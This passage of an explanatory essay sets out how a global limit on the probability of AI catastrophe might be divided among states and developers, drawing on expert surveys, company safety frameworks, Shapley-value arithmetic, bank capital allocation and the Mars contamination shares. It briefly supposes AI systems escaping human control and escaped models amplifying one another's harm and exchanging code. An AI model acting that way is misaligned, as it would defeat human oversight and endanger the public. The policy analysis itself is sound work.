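# Dividing a global limit on catastrophic AI risk among states and developers

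## What a global AI risk budget would be

A global AI risk budget is a proposed limit on the probability that AI causes a worldwide catastrophe. States would agree on the highest total probability they are willing to accept, then divide it among themselves. Each state could pass parts of its share on to the companies that build AI on its territory. No state has adopted such a budget. The idea borrows from safety engineering, where regulators set numerical limits on the chance of an accident, and from climate policy, where governments argue over how to divide a limited total of emissions.

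The main concern is frontier developers, the companies and state projects that build the most capable AI systems of their time. Their systems might help attackers cripple critical infrastructure or make biological weapons, or might escape human control. The harm would spread beyond the state that allowed the system to be built. Every state therefore has an interest in the total risk but controls only the part that arises within its borders.

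### Ceiling, budget and share

The parties would first have to define a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, gives more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples. Other writers count only human extinction. A 1 percent ceiling is far stricter under the broader definition because many more events count against it.

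The *risk ceiling* is the highest total probability of this catastrophe that the parties agree to accept over a stated period. A *risk budget* is the same ceiling treated as a quantity that the parties may use up in portions. A *share* is the portion that goes to one state, developer, system or year, and an *allocation rule* is the formula or principle that sets the shares.

The size of the ceiling, its division into shares and the period over which the budget runs are separate questions. A ceiling of 1 percent over ten years, for example, does not determine whether the United States gets half of it or a tenth. Nor does it determine whether the parties may use most of it in the first two years, as under a *cumulative budget*, or must keep to about a tenth of a percent each year, as under a series of *annual limits*. The size of the ceiling depends on how much danger people should accept in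 return for what AI offers them. Even after states have settled the size, they still have to agree on the shares and the period, where one party's gain is often another's loss.

### Limits on risk in other industries and in AI

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses "risk threshold" to mean a limit on acceptable estimated risk, where risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Other industries have long used numerical limits of this kind. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

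Both limits apply per unit of activity, so neither caps the total risk. If airlines fly twice as many hours, the expected number of such failures doubles while every aircraft still complies. At exactly the permitted rate, a fleet that flew 100 million hours a year would suffer one every ten years on average, and a fleet that flew a billion hours would suffer one every year. Aviation can tolerate this because society survives each crash and engineers learn from the wreckage. A limit per AI system would protect poorly against a global catastrophe, because developers could keep adding systems that each complied. A risk budget caps the total, which puts the parties in conflict because any share one of them uses is unavailable to the rest.

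Koessler and colleagues addressed the narrower question of how a single company should decide whether to train or release a model. They compared risk thresholds with two substitutes. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to give real help to a bomb-maker, beyond which the developer must add safeguards. A compute threshold is an amount of calculation used in training. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes "systemic risk" in general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. They judged risk thresholds the most principled of the three but the hardest to apply, because estimates of AI risk were so unreliable. They recommended setting risk thresholds, using them to work out capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. They thought regulators, rather than companies, were the most legitimate actors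 to decide how much risk is too much. They also warned that a risk threshold may tempt a company to produce artificially low estimates. The temptation would be stronger under a shared budget, because a low estimate would leave the company more room to build.

In 2024, companies did not appear to have limits of this kind. At that year's AI summit in Seoul, 16 of them promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, but under their commitments they could define those thresholds by capabilities instead of probabilities.

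Regulators have since gone further with the substitutes. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article on the website of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, lists measures on which governments have begun to converge. South Korean law and a Chinese standards framework both single out systems trained with roughly 10²⁶ operations. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, and New York gives them about 72 hours to do so. None of the listed measures limits the probability of a catastrophe. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* describes similar steps by companies. OpenAI added monitoring and security safeguards after an incident with its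 own AI agents, and in July OpenAI and Anthropic supported a call for governments to create a framework for slowing risky jumps in capability.

### The carbon budget as a model

The idea of a total that countries use up comes from climate science. Warming depends, to a good approximation, on all the carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted, so a limit on temperature implies a limit on cumulative emissions. The carbon budget is the amount that can still be emitted before reaching that limit. Each tonne one country emits leaves a tonne less for everyone else, and governments have argued for decades about whether population, past emissions or wealth should decide who may emit it. Dividing an AI risk budget would raise almost the same dispute, but tracking its use would be harder. Officials can work out a country's emissions fairly well from the fuel it burns, whereas nobody has a comparable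 way to estimate the probability of catastrophe that a new AI system adds.

### "Risk Contracts"

In 2016 a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, applied the carbon model to the risk of a world-ending catastrophe. The post, *Risk Contracts*, is subtitled "A Crackpot Idea to Save the World" and took about 35 minutes to write, according to its time stamps. It is still a useful starting point because it proposes specific rules, while most discussion of acceptable risk offers only principles.

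The proposal would create tradable rights to impose extinction risk, modeled on tradable permits for carbon dioxide. Each agent, human or artificial, would start with an allowance, for example a 5 × 10⁻¹² (five in a trillion) chance of destroying the world. The agent would subtract from its balance the probability that each action, or group of correlated actions, destroys the world, and would have to do everything in its power to keep the balance from falling below zero. Someone who wanted to run an experiment that might destroy the world could do so if they held or bought enough budget. Anyone who created a new intelligent agent would have to give it some of their own budget.

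Before transferring part of its risk budget, the giver must deduct a conservative estimate of the probability that the recipient will break the terms. If its balance is too small for the deduction, it must refuse the transfer. The deduction is severe because a breach counts against the budget as if the world had actually been destroyed.

If an agent with the full budget of 5 × 10⁻¹² wants to transfer 1 × 10⁻¹² to a recipient whose chance of cheating is also 1 × 10⁻¹², that chance is deducted first, and the agent keeps 3 × 10⁻¹² after the transfer. But if the chance of cheating is one in a million, which would be remarkably low for a person or a government, the deduction is 200,000 times the agent's whole budget, and the transfer can't go ahead. A looser ceiling would help, but not enough. A state that held a fifth of a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 could sell nothing to a buyer with more than a 1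 in 5,000 chance of breaking the agreement. Taken literally, the rule would stop nearly all trade between states. A workable version would have to treat a breach as some measured amount of extra risk instead of as the end of the world.

The author had AI particularly in mind, since the maker of an AI system has some control over whether it will keep to its contract. An AI might build a successor, which builds another, and so on without end. If each generation passes on half of its budget, the tenth has about a thousandth of the original. The shares that the generations keep (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) never add up to more than the first budget, so an endless chain can stay within a finite limit. But if one more unit of safety work halves the chance that a successor goes wrong, each generation needs one unit more than the last, and the total after *n* generations grows with the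 square of *n*. These assumptions are generous, and the author called them simplifying.

The most damaging objection in the comments was that nobody can estimate a probability of world destruction to within one part in a trillion, whereas carbon dioxide is easy to measure. Estimation is especially hard when the danger comes from conflict, because a threat might make disaster either more or less likely. The author replied that upper bounds are enough. If a designer knows that an extra checking module cuts the chance of a certain error by a known factor, they can use the budget to work out how many modules to install, much as rocket engineers decide how many duplicate components to fit. Another commenter cited Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998 although its models put its risk low, and argued that people who trust a risk model take less of the risk it covers and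 more of the risk it omits. The commenter's argument is stronger for AI, because most of the feared failures of advanced AI have never been seen, unlike the failures of duplicate hardware.

Commenters also doubted that probabilities can simply be subtracted, and that a gamble should still count against a party that has survived it. One asked where the starting figure came from, and the author conceded that it was arbitrary. The author's argument for having a common budget was stronger. Someone might find a 1 in 1,000 risk of destroying the world reasonable in exchange for an enormous personal gain, but if around 700 people each reasoned that way and gambled independently, destruction would be more likely than not.

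### A budget already overspent

An allowance of five in a trillion is tiny, but the scheme still assumes that each party starts with some of its allowance unused. Recent estimates of AI risk suggest that none is left.

Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and may then revise their ratings. In three rounds in late 2025, the panel assessed 24 kinds of AI risk over a five-year horizon. It gave 18 of them at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and organisations kept to their existing practices. Dangerous capabilities in AI systems had the highest estimate, at 21.5 percent (95 percent confidence interval 16.9 to 26.4), followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0 percent. The estimate for competitive racing between developers or states was 16.6 percent. This risk is hard to divide into shares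 because racing involves at least two parties. Even with what the researchers call pragmatic mitigations, the estimates for all 24 risks stayed above 5 percent.

These figures are averages of personal beliefs, not observed frequencies, as Saeri and colleagues point out. The categories overlap, so they can't be added together. The $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe is also low, since a single severe hurricane can cause that much damage. Estimates for a million deaths alone would presumably be lower. Estimates for extinction vary widely. Forecasters in an earlier tournament, which the same study cites, put the probability of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 percent. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on keeping AI systems aligned with their makers' intentions, gave a personal estimate above 10 percent within a decade.

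There is no agreed ceiling to compare these estimates with, but the British nuclear limit gives a sense of scale. British regulators call one plant's risk to one member of the public unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 a year. If states applied that limit to the chance of global catastrophe, the budget over five years would be about 0.05 percent. The Delphi panel's figures with mitigations are all at least a hundred times higher. Hubinger's estimate is also about a hundred times too high, and even the forecasters' 3 percent, spread evenly over the rest of the century, is about four times too high. All of these published estimates exceed the budget, though a much lower one would leave room in it.

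The parties would therefore be dividing up cuts in risk. Suppose three developers add 10, 6 and 4 percentage points to a total risk of 20 percent, and the ceiling is 1 percent. If shares are proportional to present risk, the developers get 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 points, and each has to remove 95 percent of the risk it creates. If shares are equal, the cuts are about 97, 94 and 92 percent. Either way, all three would have to change almost everything about how they work, and a fourth developer could enter only if they cut further. "Risk Contracts" would allow developers to buy shares from one another, but none of these three would have any to sell. Only states without frontier developers would have unused shares, and only if the allocation rule had given them some.

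States that don't build frontier AI would have a case for receiving some of the budget. The Delphi panel judged AI users and the affected public the most vulnerable to the risks, and assigned most of the responsibility for addressing those risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. A budget shared only among states that build frontier AI would leave out much of the population that could be harmed.

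### What governments were discussing in late 2026

By the end of 2026, governments were discussing AI catastrophe at the highest level, but not as a total amount of risk to be divided. The most ambitious plan came from the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, who on 30 November called for a "Manchester Compact" to be agreed in 2027, during the UK's presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), sets out four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

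The guardrails contain no number and give every state the same obligations. The one on independent checks would still matter to a risk budget, because a state would be unlikely to accept a rival's estimate of the rival's own risk without checking it. But the checkers may not be able to establish much. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026). The British government had not yet published its full programme. In a written answer on 27 November, the Foreign Office promised details after the G20 summit in Miami in December (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

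The United States and China, meanwhile, agreed directly with each other in September to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, after a meeting in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This rule concerns conduct, and each side can follow it without knowing how much risk the other creates.

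The two presidents were further apart on regulation. Xi called for cooperation on safety at the same gathering (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Trump acknowledged that AI had bad elements that needed careful management, but said the United States would not let regulation stifle it (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026).

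This is a serious difficulty for the British plan, which needs the support of both powers, as Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) observes. It would be a greater difficulty for a risk budget, which needs a body to record the shares, examine the estimates and say when a party has exceeded its share. In September, Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026) reported that the US wanted G20 members to create no new institutions for governing AI.

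## How separate risks combine into one total

A risk ceiling limits the chance that the catastrophe happens at all. Adding two developers' probabilities counts twice the cases in which both would cause it. A carbon budget doesn't have this problem, because tonnes of carbon dioxide add up and officials can track what remains by subtraction. The size of the error in adding probabilities depends on how the developers' failures are connected. The share of the total that each developer should answer for also depends on this, and is harder to determine.

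### Independent risks

The simplest case is independence, where learning that one developer has caused a catastrophe gives no information about the others. If developer *i* has probability pᵢ of causing one during the budget period, the world escapes only if every developer avoids it. The chance of escape is the product of the separate chances of avoiding it, so

total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ).

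If five developers each carry an independent 0.2 percent risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance that none of them does is 0.998⁵, or 99.004 percent, so the total risk is 0.996 percent. Simple addition gives 1 percent. Addition never understates the total, and here it overstates it by only 0.004 percentage points, far less than the error in any estimate of AI risk. The difference matters for larger risks. Five developers at 10 percent each add up to 50 percent, but the true total is 41 percent.

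A commenter on *Risk Contracts* objected that the amount counted against a risk budget depends on how one describes the events, and used Russian roulette as an example. A player who spins a six-chambered revolver before every pull has a one in six chance of dying each time. If seven pulls are counted separately, they use up 7/6 of the budget, which is more than certainty. Treating them as one event uses up only 1 − (5/6)⁷, or about 72 percent, which is the true chance of dying. A developer could exploit this by reporting ten releases as a single project.

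The post's author replied that the effect is negligible for small probabilities, which is true of risks like 0.2 percent. If officials recorded each risk p as −ln(1 − p), independent risks would add exactly, however they were grouped. A pull of the trigger with a 1 in 6 risk would count as 0.182, and seven pulls would total 1.276, which converts back to 72 percent. But with a 1 percent ceiling and five equal shares, this method would only raise each share from 0.2 percent to 0.2008 percent, which is hardly enough to justify using logarithms in a treaty.

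### Shared flaws

Treating the risks from different AI developers as independent is inaccurate, because the developers use similar technology. *Marginal risk is BS*, a LessWrong post that criticises how companies reason about risk, compares developers to coins that tend to land the same way. If the main uncertainty is whether a shared method of building AI is safe, one developer's failure makes the others' failures much more likely.

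In the extreme case, all five developers, each with a 0.2 percent risk, share a single flaw, and either all of them fail or none does. The total risk is then 0.2 percent, a fifth of the sum of their risks. If half of each developer's risk comes from the shared flaw and half from its own mistakes, the total is about 0.6 percent. However the risks are connected, the total is at least the largest single risk and at most the sum of them all.

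A fifth developer adds less risk when nobody knows whether the common technology is safe than when its danger is known and each failure is a separate accident. Decision Science News illustrates this effect of shared uncertainty with a version of Russian roulette in which the player must use the same gun in every round. The player can take a revolver with two bullets or pick blindly between one with one bullet and one with three. Both options carry a one in three chance of death on the first pull, but the player survives five pulls 13 percent of the time with the two-bullet gun and 22 percent of the time with the blind choice. The blind choice is safer over five pulls because a player who draws the one-bullet gun has a fair chance of surviving many rounds, while a player who draws the three-bullet gun will probably die early, so later rounds add little to the total risk. In experiments, most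 people chose the two-bullet gun.

Regulators would find it even harder to estimate how developers' failures are connected than to estimate each developer's risk, but they could avoid the problem by simply adding the risks. If the shares add up to 1 percent and every developer's true risk stays within its share, the total stays within 1 percent however the failures are connected. However, this method can leave much of the limit unused. If five developers each had a 0.2 percent risk, all from a shared flaw that would make them fail together, the sum would be 1 percent but the true total would be only 0.2 percent. The developers would then have a reasonable case for larger shares. But if regulators let each developer take 1 percent because they believed the flaw was shared, and the failures turned out to be independent, the total would be 4.9 percent.

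### Racing

Competition can change each developer's own risk, while a shared flaw does not. A developer that fears losing its lead may test less, and its risk then depends on who its competitors are.

Suppose a developer working alone carries a risk of 0.2 percent, and each rival adds 0.05 percentage points to it. With five developers, each carries a risk of 0.4 percent. If their failures are otherwise independent, the total risk is 1.98 percent, almost twice the 1 percent a regulator would get by adding up the five standalone figures. Adding the fifth developer raises the total from 1.39 to 1.98 percent. About 0.4 points come from the newcomer's systems and about 0.2 from the other four developers, who each become slightly less careful.

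A fixed share can't account for this, because one party's conduct changes how much of the budget the others use. It isn't clear whose share should shrink. If each developer is responsible for the risk of its own systems, the four older developers exceed their shares partly because of the newcomer's decision, and the newcomer isn't held responsible for hurrying them. If the whole increase counts against the newcomer, the others escape responsibility for tests they chose to skip. Counting the 0.2 points against both the newcomer and the others would count the same risk twice.

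Carbon accounting has little of this problem. The roulette commenter observed that most emitters are too small to affect the carbon price on their own. *Marginal risk is BS* counts only three to ten frontier developers, and each is large enough for the others to react to it. Emissions also have a clear source. For AI, *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation*, part of the Delegation Risk Framework website on budgeting the risks of AI systems, asks whether a risk belongs to the developer, the company that deploys the system or the user.

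AI systems may also interact. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), suggests that several escaped models might amplify one another's harmful behaviour or exchange code. An attacker might also combine two models with different strengths to do something neither could do alone. Each developer could then truthfully report zero risk from its own model, even though the combination is dangerous.

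### Three ways to attribute a joint risk

There are three common ways to divide a joint risk. Let R(S) be the total risk if only the developers in group S are active.

- **Standalone risk** is what a developer would create if nobody else were active, or R({i}).
- **Marginal risk** is what a developer adds, given what the others are already doing. It is the total with everyone active minus the total without developer *i*.
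- **The Shapley value**, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, is the average of a developer's additions over every possible order of joining. One lines the developers up in each order, notes how much the total rises when developer *i* arrives, and takes the mean.

As a formula, with *n* developers and the sum running over every group S that leaves out *i*, the Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ R(S ∪ {i}) − R(S) ].

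The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before *i*. Two developers can be ordered in only two ways, so each developer's Shapley value is the average of its standalone risk and its marginal risk.

| Two developers, each at 10% when alone | Total | Standalone, each | Marginal, each | Shapley, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 19% | 10% | 9% | 9.5% |
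| One shared flaw | 10% | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| Racing raises each to 15%, otherwise independent | 27.75% | 10% | 17.75% | 13.875% |

Only the Shapley values add up to the total in every row. With independent failures, the standalone risks add up to 20 percent and the marginal risks to 18 percent, because there is a 1 percent chance that both developers fail. The standalone risks include that 1 percent for both developers, the marginal risks include it for neither, and the Shapley values split it between them. The same is true whenever each developer's failure doesn't depend on who else is active, and the Shapley value then divides the probability of each possible catastrophe equally among the developers who would each have caused it.

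The example of the shared flaw shows why marginal risk is a poor basis for setting shares. If either developer shuts down, the other still has the flaw and the total risk is still 10 percent. Each developer's marginal risk is therefore zero, so neither is assigned any share of the risk they create together. If one then repairs its systems, the other's marginal risk rises from zero to 10 percent, although it has changed nothing.

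The gap between the total risk and the sum of the developers' marginal risks can be large even when failures have no common cause. In the comments on *Marginal risk is BS*, a reader imagined three developers, each with an 80 percent chance of building a superintelligence able to kill everyone and only a 10 percent chance of having made it safe by then. The first to build one decides the outcome. The chance of doom is 72 percent with one developer, 86.4 percent with two and 89.28 percent with three, so the third adds only 2.88 points. Assigning each developer its marginal risk would account for 8.64 points and leave more than nine-tenths of the total unassigned. The Shapley value would assign each developer 29.76 points. The post had assumed that one developer's marginal risk would be between a third and a tenth of the total. Its author accepted the correction and correctly noted that the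 original estimate works better for small risks. For three independent developers at 0.2 percent, the marginal risk of each is almost exactly a third of the total.

Courts have faced the same problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Standalone attribution gives each mine a share of zero because no mine would have caused the cancer alone. Marginal attribution also gives each mine zero because removing any one would not have prevented the cancer, even though the five together made the death certain. The Shapley value gives each mine a fifth. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold every company liable, because their law drops the usual test of whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct.

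### Marginal risk in company policies

AI companies consider marginal risk, including the risk they add to what their competitors have already created. By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred to this idea explicitly or implicitly. Meta's framework comes close to a pure marginal-risk test, because a model reaches its critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that model. Two models with the same dangerous ability could therefore both fall short of the threshold, since neither is necessary for the scenario to occur.

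In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says it may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The third version, which took effect in February 2026, drops that commitment on the grounds that total risk depends on many developers. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others went on, the world might become less safe, though it says this situation has not yet arisen. The argument implies that a careful developer's marginal risk could be negative, in which case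 a rule based on marginal risk would assign it a negative share of the total.

A change to the three-developer example shows how that could happen. Suppose a reckless developer has an 80 percent chance of building superintelligence and a 90 percent chance of making it unsafe. Alone, it creates a 72 percent risk. A more careful rival is just as likely to succeed but has only a 50 percent chance of making its system unsafe, so alone it would create a 40 percent risk. If both compete and are equally likely to finish first, the total is 67.2 percent. The careful developer's entry lowers the total by 4.8 percentage points, even though its Shapley value is 17.6 points. But if racing makes each developer's system five points more likely to be unsafe, the total returns to 72 percent. Nobody can measure a five-point difference in that likelihood, and a developer that wants to go ahead has an obvious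 reason to assume the increase is smaller.

For misuse, Williams and colleagues say a second dangerous model adds little risk only if attackers know about the competitor's riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing by using both. They consider the last condition unlikely. For loss of control, they point out that two models with a 1 percent risk each could pose twice the danger of one.

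A model's marginal risk also depends on the baseline it is compared with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a world with only 2023-level technology from one that already contains the most dangerous models available. With the later baseline, every model can look acceptable while the combined risk becomes intolerable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise warns that absolute risk may rise undetected. A developer can also make each step look harmless by taking smaller steps, as *Marginal risk is BS* observes, and ten companies that each add 1 percent to the risk in a month together add about 10 percent.

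A moving baseline would be less dangerous if a public body kept a running total of the increases in risk and refused any that would take it over the ceiling. In the three-developer example, the increases of 72, 14.4 and 2.88 percentage points add up to exactly 89.28. The body would still have to decide how to divide responsibility for that total, since the first developer would be assigned 25 times as much risk as the last for identical behaviour.

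### When no group pays too much

A state or group of states might object to being held responsible for more of a joint risk than it would create alone. A division avoids all such objections if the shares add up to the total risk and no state or group has a share larger than the risk it would create by itself. Game theorists call the set of such divisions the core.

For fixed events, meaning that each developer's failure doesn't depend on who else is active, a division of this kind always exists. The total risk is then the probability of a union of events, and a newcomer adds less to a large group than to a small one because more of its failures overlap with someone else's. The mathematical name for this property is submodularity. If every member of group S also belongs to a larger group T, then

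R(S ∪ {i}) − R(S) ≥ R(T ∪ {i}) − R(T).

Splitting the probability of each possible catastrophe equally among the developers who would have caused it shows that the division exists. A group's total share comes only from catastrophes that at least one of its members would have caused, and is never more than their full probability, so it can't exceed R(S). The resulting shares are the Shapley values.

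Some simple divisions assign a group of developers more risk than the group creates. Suppose five developers each have a risk of 0.2 percent. Three share one flaw and would fail together, while the other two fail independently, so the total is about 0.6 percent. An equal division assigns 0.12 percent to each developer, which gives the three 0.36 percent when their joint risk is only 0.2 percent. If the three were all in one country, that country would have good reason to reject this division. The Shapley value instead assigns about 0.07 percent to each of the three and about 0.2 percent to each of the others.

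When developers race, it can be impossible to divide the total risk without assigning at least one of them more than it would create alone. In the last row of the table, each developer alone would create a risk of only 10 percent, but the total is 27.75 percent, so at least one must be assigned more than 10 percent. The same problem can also arise with harm that requires two models together.

A small amount of racing between developers can push their combined risk over the ceiling. Two independent developers at 10 percent each have a combined risk of 19 percent, one point below a 20 percent ceiling. If racing raises each developer's risk above about 10.6 percent, no acceptable division remains. At 0.2 percent each, under a 0.4 percent ceiling, the margin is so small that an increase to 0.2003 percent each is already too much. Adding the separate risks is therefore more accurate under lower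 ceilings, but there is less room for any interaction between the parties. They could reserve part of the ceiling for joint effects before dividing the rest, but they would have to agree on the size of the reserve.

### The comparison with bank capital

Banks already divide a joint risk among their parts. A bank holds capital as a cushion against large losses, and because its divisions rarely all lose money at once, it needs less capital than the divisions would need separately. In *Coherent allocation of risk capital*, Denault asks how to share this saving fairly. He sets out the properties a fair allocation should have and uses game theory to find methods that satisfy them.

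*Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios* (Tasche, 2007) explains the Euler principle, which sets a charge for each division of a bank by measuring how fast the bank's total risk grows when that division expands slightly, then multiplying that rate by the division's size. Suppose two divisions have unrelated profits, each with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical swing) of $10 million. Their combined standard deviation is $14.1 million. Removing either division lowers the total by only about $4.1 million, which is its marginal risk. The two marginal risks add up to about $8.3 million, leaving much of the total unassigned. The Euler charges are about $7.1 million each and cover the whole total.

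The method also helps the bank decide which divisions to expand. If a division earns more per dollar of its Euler charge than the bank earns per dollar of total risk, a small expansion of that division improves the bank's overall return on risk. Some banks instead scale up the marginal charges until they add up to the total, but Tasche shows that the scaled charges are generally not a reliable guide to which divisions to expand. Scaling would not work at all for AI developers with one common flaw, because their marginal charges are all zero and no scaling can make them add up to 10 percent.

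Euler charges add up to the total only if doubling every activity exactly doubles the risk, a condition called homogeneity of degree 1. Standard deviation meets this condition, but probability doesn't because it can't exceed 100 percent. Suppose that doubling the activity of either of the two independent developers at 10 percent is like running a second independent copy of that developer. Their Euler charges are then about 8.5 percent each, which add up to 17.1 percent, while the true total is 19 percent. Delegation Risk Framework's *Euler Allocation* proposes using the principle for AI but says that AI lacks a suitable measure of risk. The logarithmic scale would provide one for independent risks, but not for racing, where doubling everyone's activity may more than double the danger.

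The Shapley value has no such requirement. *Comparison between Financial Theory and Cooperative Game Theory in Risk Capital Allocation* recommends it when a company adds or removes a whole division, and the related Aumann–Shapley value when activity changes gradually. Both situations occur in AI, since a state decides whether to admit another developer and a developer decides how much computing power to use.

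The comparison with banks holds only for the arithmetic. A bank can use years of records to estimate how its divisions' losses move together, and its head office can impose the result. To calculate a Shapley value for five developers, regulators would need to know the risk from every possible group of them. That requires 31 numbers, 30 of them for hypothetical worlds in which at least one of the developers doesn't exist. Even in finance, Tasche notes, critics have objected that the Euler principle doesn't suit large institutions whose divisions manage their own risks. States are far more independent than a bank's divisions, and would have to accept the model before they accepted the charges calculated from it.

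## A precedent: the shared limit on the chance of contaminating Mars

States have divided up an allowed risk at least once before, in space exploration. From the late 1960s until 1984, the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, limited the chance that spacecraft would contaminate Mars, or any other planet that might hold life, with microbes from Earth. The limit was 1 in 1,000 for each planet over the whole period in which scientists expected to search for life there. The United States and the Soviet Union each received a share, and all other nations together received another share. NASA divided the American share among its missions.

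### From sterilisation to a probability

A microbe from Earth that multiplied on Mars might hide or destroy any life there, and biologists would lose their only chance to study it. *Contamination of Mars* (Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg, 1967) gives the example of a single microbe that divides once a month with nothing to limit its growth. In less than ten years, Martian soil would hold as many microbes as Earth's soil does.

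In October 1959 Abe Silverstein, NASA's director of space flight programmes, ordered staff to sterilise any payload that might hit another world. Taken literally, the order meant removing every microbe. Treatment harsh enough to do that could also ruin the equipment, according to NASA's *When Biospheres Collide* (2015), a history of these efforts, so the agency looked for a tolerable probability instead. L. D. Jaffe of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory estimated that the best available methods could reduce the chance of a microbe surviving on a spacecraft to 1 in 10,000. A NASA conference in 1962 adopted that figure as its goal, basing it on what engineers could achieve rather than on a judgement about how much risk was acceptable.

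COSPAR took up the question at Florence in May 1964. Each study group member present gave a best estimate for every term in a formula, and the group discussed the results until it settled on a final value. Four of the nine members were American. Sagan and colleagues recalled that the only Soviet member, A. A. Imshenetskii, was ill and took no part in the estimates. However, Soviet representatives sat on the higher COSPAR bodies that approved the outcome.

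The resulting resolution set interim limits for individual spacecraft. A craft intended to land had to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying any living microbes. An unsterilised craft intended to fly past or orbit could have at most a 3 in 100,000 chance of hitting the planet by accident.

These limits applied to each craft, so the total risk grew with the number of missions. The astronomer Carl Sagan and a colleague, S. Coleman, whose analysis the Florence group used, expected 60 landers and 30 flybys and orbiters to visit Mars, with 1,200 biological experiments, according to the National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection*. If every craft had used its full limit, the flybys and orbiters would have had about a 0.09 percent chance of at least one accidental crash, and the landers would have had a further 0.6 percent chance of taking at least one living microbe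 to Mars. The chance of contamination would have been lower, because a microbe also had to escape from the craft and multiply.

### When COSPAR adopted the total

Accounts differ on when the 1 in 1,000 ceiling began. In *Planetary Quarantine*, Lawrence Hall of NASA, a member of the Florence group, dates it to 1964. But the COSPAR texts quoted in Stabekis's *COSPAR Policy Development Process* (2017) show that the 1964 resolution contained only the limits per spacecraft. A COSPAR subcommittee recommended the overall ceiling in May 1966, NASA wrote it into a directive in September 1967, and COSPAR accepted it as its "basic objective" in 1969.

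Hall's date is understandable, because the figure was already part of the reasoning in 1964. Sagan and Coleman had aimed for a 99.9 percent chance of completing the planned experiments before anyone contaminated the planet, which meant a 1 in 1,000 limit on the chance of contaminating it first. The group used their framework to work out how much risk to allow a single spacecraft. COSPAR therefore had limits for individual spacecraft five years before it formally adopted an overall limit.

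In its 1969 decision, COSPAR also assumed that biological exploration would take 20 years, ending in 1988, and that 100 missions would fly to or near the planets. Officials needed both assumptions to divide the total limit into shares. Overestimating the number of missions would make the limit on each one stricter than necessary, while underestimating it could let early missions use up what later ones needed.

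### The national shares

The 1969 text, as Stabekis quotes it, does not specify any country's share. According to NASA's history, COSPAR set the limits for individual missions until 1966. It then let the launching countries make some of these decisions and divided the total limit as follows.

| Nation | Limit for each planet | Portion of the total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.4 in 10,000 | 44% |
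| Soviet Union | 4.4 in 10,000 | 44% |
| All other nations together | 1.2 in 10,000 | 12% |
| Total | 10 in 10,000 | 100% |

The history gives no reason for this split. It can't have been based on population, because most of the world shared 12 percent. It also doesn't look like strict grandfathering, since the two superpowers received equal shares regardless of what each had already launched. The simplest explanation is political: both rivals could accept equal shares, and a small reserve let other countries join later without reopening the bargain. But if France and Japan had both wanted to land on Mars, they would have needed another rule for dividing the 12 percent.

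### The formula

A share is useful only if officials can estimate how much of it a mission will use. NASA and COSPAR did this by multiplying the steps that lead from a microbe on the launch pad to a colony on Mars. In the version that the National Academies describe, the probability of contamination is

P_c = N₀ × R × P_S × P_I × P_R × P_g.

- **N₀** is the number of microbes on the spacecraft before anyone sterilises it.
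- **R** is the fraction that remains after sterilisation.
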